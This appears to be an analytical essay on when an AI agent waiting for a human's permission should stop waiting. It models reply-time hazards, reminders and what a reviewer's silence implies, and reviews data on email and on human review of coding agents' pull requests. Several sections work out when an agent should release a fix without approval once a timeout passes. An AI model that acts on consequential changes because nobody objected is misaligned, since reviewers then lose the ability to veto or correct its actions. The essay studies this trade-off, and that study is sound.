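A reply that may never come is an extreme case of a heavy-tailed reply time. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a random time heavy-tailed if, for every positive rate μ, the ratio S(t)/e^(−μt) reaches arbitrarily large values as t grows, which means that S falls more slowly than every exponential. They warn that different fields use the term for different properties, including a falling hazard.

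A reply time can have a falling hazard without being heavy-tailed. If the agent doesn't know which of two engineers has its request, and they reply at rates of 1 and 0.06, the hazard falls throughout, but the chance of silence still shrinks about as fast as e^(−0.06t) in the long run. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, write that uncertainty about a constant rate in effect produces a heavy-tailed mixture. That is true if the rate follows a gamma distribution, but in general it requires that the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

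If the reply time is heavy-tailed and rG + c is positive, waiting indefinitely is never the best plan. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. (It takes V to be greater than G, since otherwise the agent should stop at once anyway.)

If waiting indefinitely were at least as good as every finite timeout, the part of the wait after any time τ could not lower the agent's payoff, so

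∫_τ^∞ e^(−rt) S(t)[h(t) − h*] dt ≥ 0.

Let K(τ) be the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend waiting after τ:

K(τ) = ∫_τ^∞ e^(−rt) S(t) dt.

Since h(t)S(t) is the rate at which S falls, integrating the first term of the inequality by parts turns it into

e^(−rτ) S(τ) ≥ (r + h*)K(τ).

The left side is also the rate at which K falls as τ grows. K therefore shrinks at a proportional rate of at least r + h* per hour, so K(τ) is at most K(0)e^(−(r+h*)τ).

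S never rises, so the hour before τ contributes at least e^(−rτ)S(τ) to K(τ − 1). Combining this with the limit on K gives

S(τ) ≤ K(0) e^(r+h*) e^(−h*τ).

The chance of silence would then fall at least as fast as an exponential with rate h*, and that contradicts the heavy tail.

The argument holds only if K(0) is finite. With a positive discount rate r, K(0) can't exceed 1/r. Without discounting, K(0) is the average reply time, and if that is infinite, waiting indefinitely has an infinite expected loss and is worse than any finite timeout.

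The proof doesn't require the hazard to fall steadily, so the result also covers reviewers who go home at night. But the result doesn't guarantee a short timeout. Suppose the chance of a fault is 0.2, so the agent would drop the fix if it stopped, and waiting costs only 0.1 per hour. The threshold is then 0.1/80 = 0.00125, and for an unknown rate with a = 1 and b = 10, the best timeout is 790 hours, or about 33 days. If waiting cost nothing, rG + c would be zero and the agent should never stop.

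A finite timeout doesn't require a heavy tail either. The reply time for engineers with rates of 1 and 0.04 has no heavy tail, but their five-hour timeout is finite because the hazard levels off below h*.

### Searching while the question is open

In Wang and colleagues' model, agents can search old records while they wait. The records may not contain the missing requirement, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept, so a search, like a request to a person, may never produce an answer.

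Let m be the probability that the records contain the requirement and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

mα(1 − α)^k / (1 − m + m(1 − α)^k).

The agent should eventually stop searching, because the chance of success falls towards zero as failures add up, but it can leave its question to the human open for as long as it takes, because the human's chance of being free stays the same.

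In their example with a limit of five failed searches, the human is free half the time, and each period of delay reduces the payoff by 1, as does her time to answer. A successful search while the question is open saves her answer and an average wait of two periods, which together are worth 3. If a search reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent should search whenever the chance of success is above 3.3%. With m = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure.

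If she were free one period in ten, a successful search would save 11 instead of 3, but the limit would rise only from five failures to seven. Each failure roughly halves the chance of success, so even a much larger saving justifies only a few more attempts.

Before asking, the agent must also consider the penalty for interrupting the person. In the same example, Wang and colleagues find that the agent should ask at once if the penalty is at most 1.5, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Once the agent has asked, the penalty no longer matters and the limit is five failures.

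Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask earlier. Wang and colleagues compare an agent that has finished everything else with one that has a single unit of work left. In one of their examples, there is an even chance that the records contain the requirement, and one search will find it if they do. The agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, but the agent with work left should ask immediately, because if the human is available, the agent gets its answer while doing work it had to do anyway. Asking immediately raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better plan.

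Having other useful work to do lowers the waiting cost c for the shop's agent. If c fell from 2 to 0.5 per hour, the threshold would fall from 0.048 to 0.018, and the best timeout for the new engineer would rise from 10.8 to 45.6 hours.

The unlimited wait in this model depends on the human always answering eventually and on the agent knowing the probability that she is free. If the agent had to estimate that probability, each period in which she wasn't free would lower the estimate. The expected wait would then grow, and it might become worthwhile for the agent to resume searching after it had stopped.

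### Do people adjust how long they wait?

McGuire and Kable tested whether people learn when to stop waiting, using 40 participants at a shopping mall in New Jersey. Each participant had ten minutes to earn money. Waiting for a light to go out paid 15 cents, but the participant could take 1 cent at any moment and move on. A new trial began two seconds after either payment.

For half of the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 seconds. The hazard rose during each wait, and the best policy was never to quit. For the other half, a quarter of the delays were shorter than 0.8 seconds and another quarter were longer than 15.9 seconds, with a maximum of 90 seconds. These delays approximated a heavy-tailed distribution, and the hazard fell over the range that mattered for deciding when to quit.

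With the long-tailed delays, the best policy earns a participant about 1.9 cents per second, so each second of waiting costs that much. Waiting successfully pays 14 cents more than quitting, so the threshold hazard is 1.9/14, or about 0.14 per second. The hazard falls to that level after about two seconds, which matches the best quitting time McGuire and Kable calculated from total earnings.

The participants adjusted their waiting to the pattern of delays. McGuire and Kable measured how long each person was willing to wait, up to 11 seconds. The median was 9.7 seconds with the evenly spread delays and 3.3 seconds with the long-tailed ones. The difference began to appear within about the first minute.

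But participants were much better at learning to wait than at learning when to stop. The best policy would have earned about $11.25 in either group. The median participant earned $10.69 with the evenly spread delays and $7.29 with the long-tailed ones. Some people in the long-tailed group often took the cent immediately, which was a poor policy under either distribution. On trials where people in that group waited at least one second, the group's median willingness to wait was 7.4 seconds, much longer than the best quitting time.

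McGuire and Kable suggest several reasons. When delays are evenly spread, the only possible mistake is quitting too early, whereas a finite timeout can be too short or too long. People may also start with a preference for patience, or want to see how long the delay will turn out to be.

Later experiments found the same adjustment. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) reports that people waited longer where persistence was rewarded than where it wasn't. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, people again learned to wait less when long waits were unproductive, and stress did not change this.

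*Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* argues that people who start waiting and then give up may be acting on reasonable beliefs about the delay rather than failing at self-control. In several everyday settings, people predicted a longer remaining wait the longer they had already waited. The paper uses this to explain differences between people in the "marshmallow test", in which a child can have a small treat now or wait for a better one. A child may give up after several minutes because she now expects a longer wait, without having changed her mind about which treat she prefers.

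McGuire and Kable point out that participants in their task learned the exact delay when they waited for the reward, but when they quit, they learned only that it was longer than they had waited. An agent that learns reply times from experience has the same problem. If the shop's agent always released its fixes after two hours and ignored any later replies, it would never find out whether engineers often reply in the third hour.

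### Reminders

A reminder may raise the hazard again. The mathematics of restarting a task gives a way to work out when it will. In Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, a task takes a random time, and if it isn't finished after a fixed interval τ, it starts again from the beginning. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. An attempt lasts ∫₀^τ S(t) dt on average and succeeds with probability 1 − S(τ), so the average time to completion is

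M(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt / (1 − S(τ)).

This is finite even if the average time without restarts is infinite.

In *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*, Eliazar and Reuveni (2020) describe how restarting a task every τ hours repeats the first τ hours of its hazard rate indefinitely. If the hazard falls over time, restarts keep it near its higher early values, so for any τ they shorten the average wait and make very long waits less likely. If the hazard rises, restarts do the opposite. If it is constant, restarts don't change the wait.

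Suppose the shop's engineer has an 80% chance of taking up each message. If she does, she replies at a rate of 0.125 per hour; otherwise she forgets it. Without reminders, the average reply time is infinite and the best timeout is 14.9 hours. If a daily reminder replaces the earlier message and has the same 80% chance, the average reply time falls to 14.3 hours. Waiting indefinitely is worth 14.8 without reminders and 54.4 with them. The best timeout without reminders is worth 53.1, so the agent should keep waiting and send the daily reminders.

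More frequent reminders would shorten the average further, towards a limit of 10 hours. That limit assumes a constant stream of reminders, which no engineer would tolerate. If we subtract 5 for the attention each reminder takes, the best interval between reminders is about 10 hours, and the plan is worth 57.0.

A reminder can also come too early. One example in Eliazar and Reuveni has the survival function S(t) = 1/(1 + t²), with a hazard that rises until t = 1 and then falls. If t is in hours, the average wait without restarts is 1.57 hours. Restarting every half hour raises it to 2.32 hours, because each restart comes before the hazard peaks. Restarting every 2.3 hours instead lowers the average to 1.38 hours.

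At the best interval, the average time to completion equals one divided by the hazard when the interval ends. Pandey and colleagues found the same rule for rebooting silent servers, except that theirs uses the reboot time where this one uses the average time for a fresh attempt.

The rising part of the example applies to reminders only if a reminder undoes progress, for instance by moving the request to the back of a queue. Most reminders leave the original message in place, and an engineer who remembers the request can still answer it. The restart model will therefore often understate how much a reminder helps.

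Where the hazard both rises and falls, restarts can also move the average wait and the longest waits in opposite directions. In Eliazar and Reuveni's physics example of a particle drifting towards a target, restarts raise the average time only slightly but greatly reduce the chance of an extremely long one. A shop that mainly wants to avoid very long delays might accept a slightly longer average wait.

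All these results assume that each attempt has a fresh chance of a reply, and whether that holds depends on why the engineer is silent. Suppose the 20% chance of no reply comes from her being on leave until after the fix has lost its value, not from forgetting. The hazard and the best timeout of 14.9 hours stay the same, but a reminder no longer helps because she is still away. An agent can't tell from the reply times of earlier requests alone whether reminders would work, unless some of those requests included reminders.

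If the agent thinks either explanation is possible, it can compare sending a reminder with stopping. Suppose it reaches hour 14.9 without an answer and can send one reminder at a cost of 5. If the engineer has forgotten the request, the reminder again has an 80% chance of success. If she remembers it, the reminder doesn't change her reply rate. The reminder is worth sending only if forgetting explains at least about half of the requests that would otherwise never get an answer.

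Asking someone else is often closer to a fresh attempt than sending a reminder is. In the example with reply rates of 1 and 0.04, five hours of silence almost certainly mean that the slower engineer has the request. A reminder won't change her rate. If the agent sends the request to her faster colleague, waiting for that reply is worth 87.1.

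## What does silence say about the proposed action?

An engineer who spots a fault in a fix may object at once and leave sound fixes for later. Or she may approve a sound fix within a minute but spend a day working out what bothers her about a faulty one. In either case, the agent learns something about the fix from not hearing back. It would learn nothing about the fix this way if replies came equally fast for sound and faulty fixes.

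Let h_g(t) be the hazard of a reply if the action is sound and h_b(t) the hazard if it is harmful, with survival functions S_g(t) and S_b(t). The reviewer again makes no mistakes, so she approves every sound action and vetoes every harmful one. After a silence of length t, Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm:

p(t) = pS_b(t) / [pS_b(t) + (1 − p)S_g(t)].

Differentiating this gives

p′(t) = −[h_b(t) − h_g(t)] p(t)(1 − p(t)).

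If vetoes come faster than approvals, the probability of harm falls as the silence lengthens, and if approvals come faster, it rises.

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) derives the same equation for someone who divides her attention between two sources of evidence. A juror who looks only for proof of guilt and finds none becomes more confident that the defendant is innocent. If she looks equally hard for proof of guilt and proof of innocence and finds neither, her belief doesn't change.

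### The veto rule and the approval rule

Suppose the agent will act when it stops waiting, and it considers waiting slightly longer. If the action is sound, an approval only lets the agent do what it was about to do anyway. If the action is harmful, a veto prevents the loss L. Vetoes come at the rate p(t)h_b(t), so a little more waiting pays while

p(t)h_b(t)L > c + rA(t),

where A(t) = (1 − p(t))B − p(t)L is the current value of acting alone. The chance of an approval doesn't appear in the rule, although h_g still affects how p(t) changes.

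Now suppose the agent will drop the action when it stops. A veto then changes nothing, while an approval gains B. A little more waiting pays while

(1 − p(t))h_g(t)B > c.

If the two hazards are equal, both rules reduce to the earlier comparison with h*.

### When objections come faster

Let the shop's engineer reply at a rate of 0.2 per hour if the fix is faulty and 0.05 if it is sound, so that she takes 5 hours on average to object and 20 to approve. With the shop's payoffs, the veto rule is

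100p(t) > 3 − 6p(t),

so the agent should wait while the chance of a fault is above 2.8%. That chance starts at 10% and reaches 2.8% after 8.9 hours, when the agent should release the fix. The plan is worth 62.9, compared with 40 for releasing the fix at once and 44.0 for waiting indefinitely.

The best timeout is finite even though each of the two rates is constant. The overall hazard falls from 0.065 towards 0.05, much as it falls when the agent doesn't know which engineer has its request. But it never falls below the old threshold of 0.048, so an agent that ignored the link between a reply's speed and its answer would wait indefinitely.

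At first, waiting loses 2.4 per hour but gains 1.9 per hour from possible replies and another 8.1 per hour because releasing the fix becomes more valuable as the silence continues. Using the initial payoffs in the old comparison would lead to the opposite mistake of releasing the fix immediately, because that comparison leaves out the 8.1.

Faster approvals lengthen the timeout, because silence is then weaker evidence that the fix is sound. If the engineer approved sound fixes at 0.15 per hour instead of 0.05, the agent should wait 26.8 hours. If she replied only to object, it should wait 6.7 hours, and the plan would still be worth 59.5.

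Silence can also justify an action that the agent would otherwise drop. If the loss from a fault were 1,000, releasing the fix at once would be worth −10, but the agent should release it after 13.6 hours without an objection. The longer wait is consistent with Che and Mierendorff's model, in which the decision maker gathers evidence over a wider range of beliefs when mistakes cause larger losses.

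All this depends on the engineer catching faults. Suppose she had the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and wrongly refused 3% of sound fixes. Even if she still replied four times as fast to faulty fixes, her refusals would add only about 1.2 per hour at the start. In that case, the agent should release the fix at once.

### When approvals come faster

If the rates are reversed, the same silence becomes a warning. The table compares the two cases.

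| Hours of silence | Chance of a fault, objections faster | Value of releasing | Chance of a fault, approvals faster | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 66 | 17% | −1 |
| 9 | 2.8% | 83 | 30% | −80 |
| 24 | 0.3% | 98 | 80% | −382 |

When approvals come faster, releasing the fix without a reply stops being worthwhile after 3.9 hours. The approval rule then applies, and the agent should wait while 20(1 − p(t)) is above 2, where p(t) is the chance of a fault. That chance reaches 90% after 29.3 hours, and the agent should then drop the fix. This plan is worth 74.2.

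An agent that mistakenly swapped the rates would release the fix after 8.9 hours, when the chance of a fault is about 30%, and this plan would be worth only 48.5.

Like the earlier threshold, these rules compare stopping now with stopping a moment later, and they can make the agent stop too soon. At the start, the veto rule narrowly favours waiting, by 2.5 to 2.4. If the engineer objected to faulty fixes at 0.04 per hour instead of 0.05, the rule would no longer favour waiting, but waiting for an approval and eventually dropping the fix if none came would still be worth about 74.

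Economists call this kind of evidence "good news". *Balanced Social Learning*, a 2026 paper on how people learn from one another, gives the example of a technology that can produce a breakthrough only if it is valuable. The longer people go without seeing a breakthrough, the more pessimistic they become about the technology.

### Requests that nobody sees

An engineer who never saw the request cannot object to it. In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, a study of the journal PLOS ONE, 9% to 17% of invitations to review a paper got no response, depending on who had suggested the reviewer. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that 6.9% of 33,596 code changes proposed by AI agents were still open when the data were collected, though some may have been recent.

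Let z be the chance that the engineer never sees the request, whether or not the fix is faulty. Then

S_b(t) = z + (1 − z)e^(−0.2t) and S_g(t) = z + (1 − z)e^(−0.05t).

The table gives the chance of a fault when objections are faster.

| Hours of silence | Always seen | 20% never seen | 50% never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 24 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
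| 48 | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

With z = 0.2, the chance of a fault falls to 4.4% after about 15 hours and then climbs back towards 10%. By then, the engineer most likely never saw the request, in which case her silence is no evidence about the fix.

The best timeout becomes shorter because a veto is less likely to come. With z = 0.2, the agent should release the fix after 7.1 hours, when the chance of a fault is 5.4%. With z = 0.5, it should do so after 4.0 hours, when the chance is still 8.1%. The agent then accepts this risk because further waiting is unlikely to reduce it, not because the engineer has consented.

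When a mistake would be very harmful, silence may never justify releasing the fix. Suppose the loss is 2,500, so that releasing the fix is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 3.8%. If the engineer sees every request, the agent should release the fix after 19.8 hours of silence. If she misses a fifth of them, the chance of a fault never falls below 4.4%, so the agent should never release the fix without approval and should drop it after 33.7 hours. If a receipt shows that she read the request when it arrived, the agent should again release the fix after 19.8 hours of silence.

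### Silence in a card game

*The Mind* is a cooperative card game in which players must work out what a partner's silence means. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) compares people with AI systems on a two-player version. Each player holds some cards numbered between 1 and 100, and together they must play all their cards in ascending order without communicating. A player who holds the 40 when the last card played was the 20 has to decide how long to wait. The longer the partner plays nothing, the less likely the partner is to hold a card between 20 and 40.

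This resembles the shop with faster objections, because a partner who holds a lower card will probably play it soon, which prevents the mistake. Yang and colleagues built a partner that applies Bayes' rule to the silence, using a hazard that depends on the card, and plays once it is 85% confident that it holds the lowest card. They also built one that waits a fixed time for each step between card numbers, versions of both that adjust to the other player's speed, and one that plays at random.

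The study tested 150 people, three AI agents that played through the same screen as the people, and ten language models that received the game state as text. All three groups generally did best with the Bayesian partners. The Bayesian model also best described how larger language models played, and how people played with the more complex partners. With simpler partners, a model with a constant waiting time often described people's play better.

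People improved more consistently with practice. Their error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with the fixed-time partners and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the Bayesian ones. GPT-6 made fewer errors at first, but its rate barely changed with the fixed-time partners (9.5% to 9.4%) and fell from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian ones. The agents that used the screen could match people's success rate but took much longer.

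Some of the language models seemed to respond to how many times they had been asked whether to wait, rather than how much time had passed. An agent with the same weakness might give up sooner just because it checked for replies more often.

The artificial partners always follow the game, so a player never has to consider whether a partner has seen the cards. Yang and colleagues didn't pair people with each other. The results show that people and some models can draw sensible conclusions from silence, but not that they would do so when a reviewer may be away from her desk.

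### Do objections come faster in practice?

No published study seems to have measured whether people take longer to answer an agent's permission request when the action is actually harmful. The closest evidence mostly suggests that people refuse more slowly than they approve.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes that coding agents proposed to make software run faster. Maintainers accepted 57% of the 1,105 fixes that had reached a decision. The median time to acceptance was 1.2 hours, compared with 24.3 hours for rejection. Only 6% of acceptances took more than a week, but 26% of rejections did.

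Part of this gap has little to do with review. In 306 cases, the person running the agent accepted its fix, and 209 of those acceptances came within an hour, almost always without a written comment. Without these 306 cases, about 30% of acceptances came within an hour, compared with 22% of rejections. The coding agent Devin also automatically closed 37 of its own fixes after more than a week of inactivity. Without those, rejections still made up about 70% of the decisions that took more than a week, compared with 41% of all decisions.

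These figures measure how quickly verdicts came, and verdicts don't always match the quality of the fix. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 accepted fixes, only 18 delivered the promised improvement. Of 23 rejected fixes they could run, 6 worked as described.

Conversation shows the same pattern on a much shorter timescale. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) describes a comparison of ten languages in which people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, significantly so in seven. In English, when a reply to a request, offer or similar proposal took 700 milliseconds or more, it was a refusal or other unwelcome answer about two-thirds of the time. Listeners seem to know this, because in Bögels and colleagues' own experiment a quick "no" produced a brain response associated with unexpected words, compared with a quick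 "yes", but the difference disappeared after a one-second pause. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* quotes a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, supplies the answer "Probably not" for them.

A pause on the telephone comes from someone who has heard the question, but an engineer may be silent for hours because she is busy. In slower forms of review, a longer wait doesn't always go with rejection either. *A retrospective analysis of submissions, acceptance rate, open peer review operations* found that reviewers at one medical journal took an average of 35.3 days over papers it rejected and 40.3 days over papers it accepted, though the difference was not statistically significant.

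The meaning of silence can also depend on the reviewer's habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), classified 227 people who trained a program by rewarding or punishing its actions. 125 of them usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while only 6 usually punished mistakes and ignored correct actions. If a trainer always rewards what she thinks is correct, never punishes, and misjudges a fifth of actions, silence is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. Loftin and colleagues' program mastered the task in 50% of sessions when it inferred each trainer's habit, compared with 23% for a version that assumed trainers usually respond to both correct and wrong actions.

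Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, found that a program learning to play Pac-Man did better when it treated its teachers' silence as approval, even if the teachers had been told that it would treat silence as disapproval. This doesn't show that silence means approval in general, because the moves the teachers judged were mostly better than random, so treating every move as good would also have helped.

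The shop's agent could estimate the approval and veto rates from its own log by timing approvals and vetoes separately. If a tenth of fixes are faulty, 100 requests would produce only about ten vetoes, and the standard error of the estimated veto rate would be roughly a third of the rate itself. The agent would also need to know which unanswered requests the engineer had seen.

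## What do records of human reply times show?

Most people who answer an email do so quickly, but a few take days or weeks. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 187 million emails that 2 million Yahoo Mail users exchanged in pairs over several months. The most likely reply time was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours.

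Memoryless reply times couldn't produce these figures. With a mean of 19 hours, they would have a median of about 13 hours, and about 29% of them would be longer than a day. In the Yahoo data, a few very late replies raise the mean. The replies that took more than a day must have averaged at least 3.9 days.

The average hazard between times a and b is ln(S(a)/S(b))/(b − a). For the first 47 minutes, this is ln(1/0.5)/0.783, or about 0.88 per hour. From 47 minutes to 24 hours, assuming exactly 90% of replies arrive within a day, it is ln(0.5/0.1)/23.2, or about 0.07 per hour. The average hazard falls more than tenfold, but the later figure is still above the shop's threshold of 0.048.

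People answered more slowly at night and at weekends, so an agent may do best to wait until the night or weekend is over. On days when users received more email, they answered a smaller share of it but took no longer to reply when they did. A busy reviewer may therefore be more likely to ignore a request than to answer it late, and a record of reply times alone would not show this.

### Power laws and lognormals

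Researchers have disagreed about how long reply times are distributed. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási used email records from a university with several thousand users. He found that the probability density of one user's reply times fell roughly as 1/t, a power law with exponent 1. To explain this, he proposed that people keep a list of tasks and always do the most important one next. They deal with important messages at once, while unimportant ones wait as more important tasks keep arriving. If people instead took tasks in random order or in order of arrival, the probability of a long wait would fall exponentially with its length.

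Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, applied the idea to the letters of Darwin, Einstein and Freud. The records hold 14,121 letters to or from Darwin and 30,801 to or from Einstein. They matched each letter a scientist received with the next one he sent to the same person. The density of reply times t fell roughly as t^(−3/2) for delays ranging from days to years. In their models, the exponent is 3/2 if the list of tasks can grow without limit and 1 if its length is fixed. But they acknowledge that many of the slowest "replies" renewed a lapsed friendship.

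In *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalysed the university emails, which came from 3,188 accounts over 83 days. They compared the power law with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve, and rejected the power law. Across 724 users, a combination of two lognormals fitted best, with one peak at about an hour and the other at about two days.

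They also found problems in the data. Barabási's graph included replies sent in less than six seconds, the fastest time two of the researchers could manage when answering emails without reading them. The records don't show which emails are replies, so an unrelated message sent three days later counts as a reply.

Formentin, Lovison and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication*, found a way to reconcile these results. They measured each wait by how many messages the person sent before replying, not in hours. On this measure, letters, emails and texts all followed power laws with average exponents near 3/2, up to a cutoff. In ordinary time, email replies had two peaks and then a power-law tail, which typically began between about 3 and 28 hours. Stouffer and colleagues had tested the power law only with exponent 1 and only on waits of up to 10,000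 seconds (2.8 hours), so their test doesn't rule out a tail that starts later.

### What each shape means for the timeout

If the density falls as t^(−α) and α is greater than 1, the hazard after a long wait is about (α − 1)/t. With exponent 3/2, this is 1/(2t), which falls to the shop's threshold after about 10.4 hours. With exponent 1, the wait must have a maximum, M, because otherwise the total probability would be infinite. The hazard is then 1/(t ln(M/t)), which falls until about 37% of M has passed and then rises, because a reply must come by M.

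| Reply times | How the hazard changes | Best plan in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Stop at once or wait indefinitely |
| Power law, exponent 3/2 | Falls towards zero | Stop after about 10.4 hours |
| Power law, exponent 1, at most a week | Falls for the first 62 hours, then rises | Stop after about 6.4 hours |
| One lognormal | Rises, then falls towards zero | Finite timeout |
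| Two lognormals | Can rise and fall twice | Finite timeout, before or after the second peak |

A single lognormal distribution with a median of 47 minutes and 91% of replies within a day has a mean of about 20 hours, close to the Yahoo figure. Its hazard falls to the shop's threshold after about 13 hours. It fits the fastest replies badly because its most likely reply time is a few seconds rather than two minutes, but this hardly affects the timeout.

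The power laws and the lognormals all give the shop a finite timeout, so the dispute matters mainly for its length. A cutoff can change this. In the model that Vázquez and colleagues use for letters, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential, and the hazard levels off at

μ(1 − √ρ)²,

where μ is how many tasks the person can finish per hour and ρ is the rate at which tasks arrive divided by μ. Suppose the shop's engineer can finish one task per hour. If tasks arrive at half that rate, the hazard levels off at 0.086, so the agent should wait indefinitely. If they arrive at 90% of it, the hazard levels off at 0.0026, so the agent needs a finite timeout. The change comes at about 61%.

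### Messages that never get an answer

Kooti and colleagues' study covers reply times only for messages that got a reply, and only between pairs who had each replied to the other at least five times. Leaving out unanswered messages makes the hazard look too high, as it did when the shop's agent discarded the unanswered fifth of its log.

To illustrate the size of the bias, suppose 40% of messages never got an answer. The values in the table are based on the shop's payoffs and a constant hazard within each interval.

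| | Replies only | 40% never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Still waiting after 47 minutes | 50% | 70% |
| Still waiting after 24 hours | 10% | 46% |
| Hazard in the first 47 minutes | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Hazard from then to 24 hours | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| Value of a 47-minute timeout | 63.6 | 53.4 |
| Value of a 24-hour timeout | 69.1 | 35.7 |

Including the unanswered messages lowers the later reply hazard from above the threshold of 0.048 to below it. An agent that had learned only from answered messages would wait at least a day, expecting a value of 69.1. The actual value of waiting would be 35.7, less than the 40 from releasing the fix at once.

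Even if only about 9% of messages never got an answer, the later hazard would be down to the threshold. If 40% never got one, the 13-hour timeout calculated from the single lognormal would shrink to about 3 hours.

### Estimating a hazard from an incomplete log

A request that is still open when a log ends is censored, meaning its reply time is known only to be longer than the time observed. Leaving out these requests makes people look faster than they are, while counting them as never answered makes people look less responsive, because some may still get a reply.

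To estimate the reply hazard in an interval, the agent divides the number of replies in that interval by the total time requests spent waiting in it. Each request counts as waiting until it gets a reply or its record in the log ends.

Suppose 60 of the shop's requests were still open after an hour. Engineers answered 15 of them during the second hour, and the log ended halfway through that hour for another 10. The other 35 stayed open for the full hour. If the 15 answered requests waited an average of half an hour, the total waiting time in the second hour is 35 + 7.5 + 5 = 47.5 hours, and the hazard is 15/47.5, or 0.32 per hour. Leaving out the 10 censored requests would raise the estimate to 0.35.

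The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival function in the same way. At each reply time, it multiplies the current estimate of S by the fraction of open requests still being tracked that did not receive a reply at that time. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) applies it to proposed code changes in a scientific software project, counting either acceptance or rejection as the event and treating changes that remain open as censored. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) counts only acceptance as the event. An agent waiting for permission should count refusals too, because a refusal is also a reply.

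Both approaches assume that requests leave the log for reasons unrelated to how soon a reply would have come. If the shop's agent withdrew requests whenever it saw the engineer had gone on leave, the remaining requests would make her look more responsive than she is.

The log can't show whether a request that is still open will ever get an answer. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, separates the chance of any reply from the speed of the replies that do come. The shop's agent may not need this distinction. If the hazard only falls, the agent needs to know its value only until it drops below h*. A log that follows every request for two days is therefore enough to set a ten-hour timeout, even if some replies take a month.

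### How people respond to agents' code changes

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which someone accepts ("merges") or closes. It is the closest widely recorded equivalent to the shop's request. Much of the evidence on agents comes from AIDev, a public dataset. Its most studied part has 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

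The time to a decision varies greatly between agents. The medians below come from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), and the shares of pull requests merged in under a minute come from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Median time to decision | Merged in under a minute |
|---|---|---|
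| OpenAI Codex | 0.02 hours | 42.9% |
| Cursor | 0.9 hours | not given |
| Claude Code | 2.0 hours | 2.9% |
| Devin | 8.9 hours | 1.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 13.0 hours | 0.1% |

As with email, a few long waits raise the averages. Nachuma and Zibran found a mean wait of 19.4 hours for Codex and more than 80 hours for Copilot and Devin.

Many of the fastest decisions are probably not replies to a waiting agent. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, who can merge them straight away. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. If the shop's agent counted the six-minute merges as replies, it would estimate an initial hazard of more than 5 per hour, which could be far too high for an engineer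 who is busy elsewhere.

Watanabe and colleagues found that people commented on only 7,408 of the pull requests, or 22%. They report the time to the first comment only as scores relative to the average, not in hours. Pull requests from Codex and Devin tended to get comments sooner, but differences between agents explained only about 2% of the variation.

Studies of first responses must also exclude comments from other programs. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically began within one to five minutes. Counting these reviews as human replies would make people look much faster than they are.

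Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests in AIDev. A human reviewed 5,350 of them, or about 16%. Developers can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, so people may have looked at some of the others.

The low rate may also reflect the projects more than the agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 31% of the people's.

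Review has since become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied another sample of GitHub projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Among agents' merged pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% in early 2026. But 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The choice of timeout depends instead on whether that developer is the person the agent asked.

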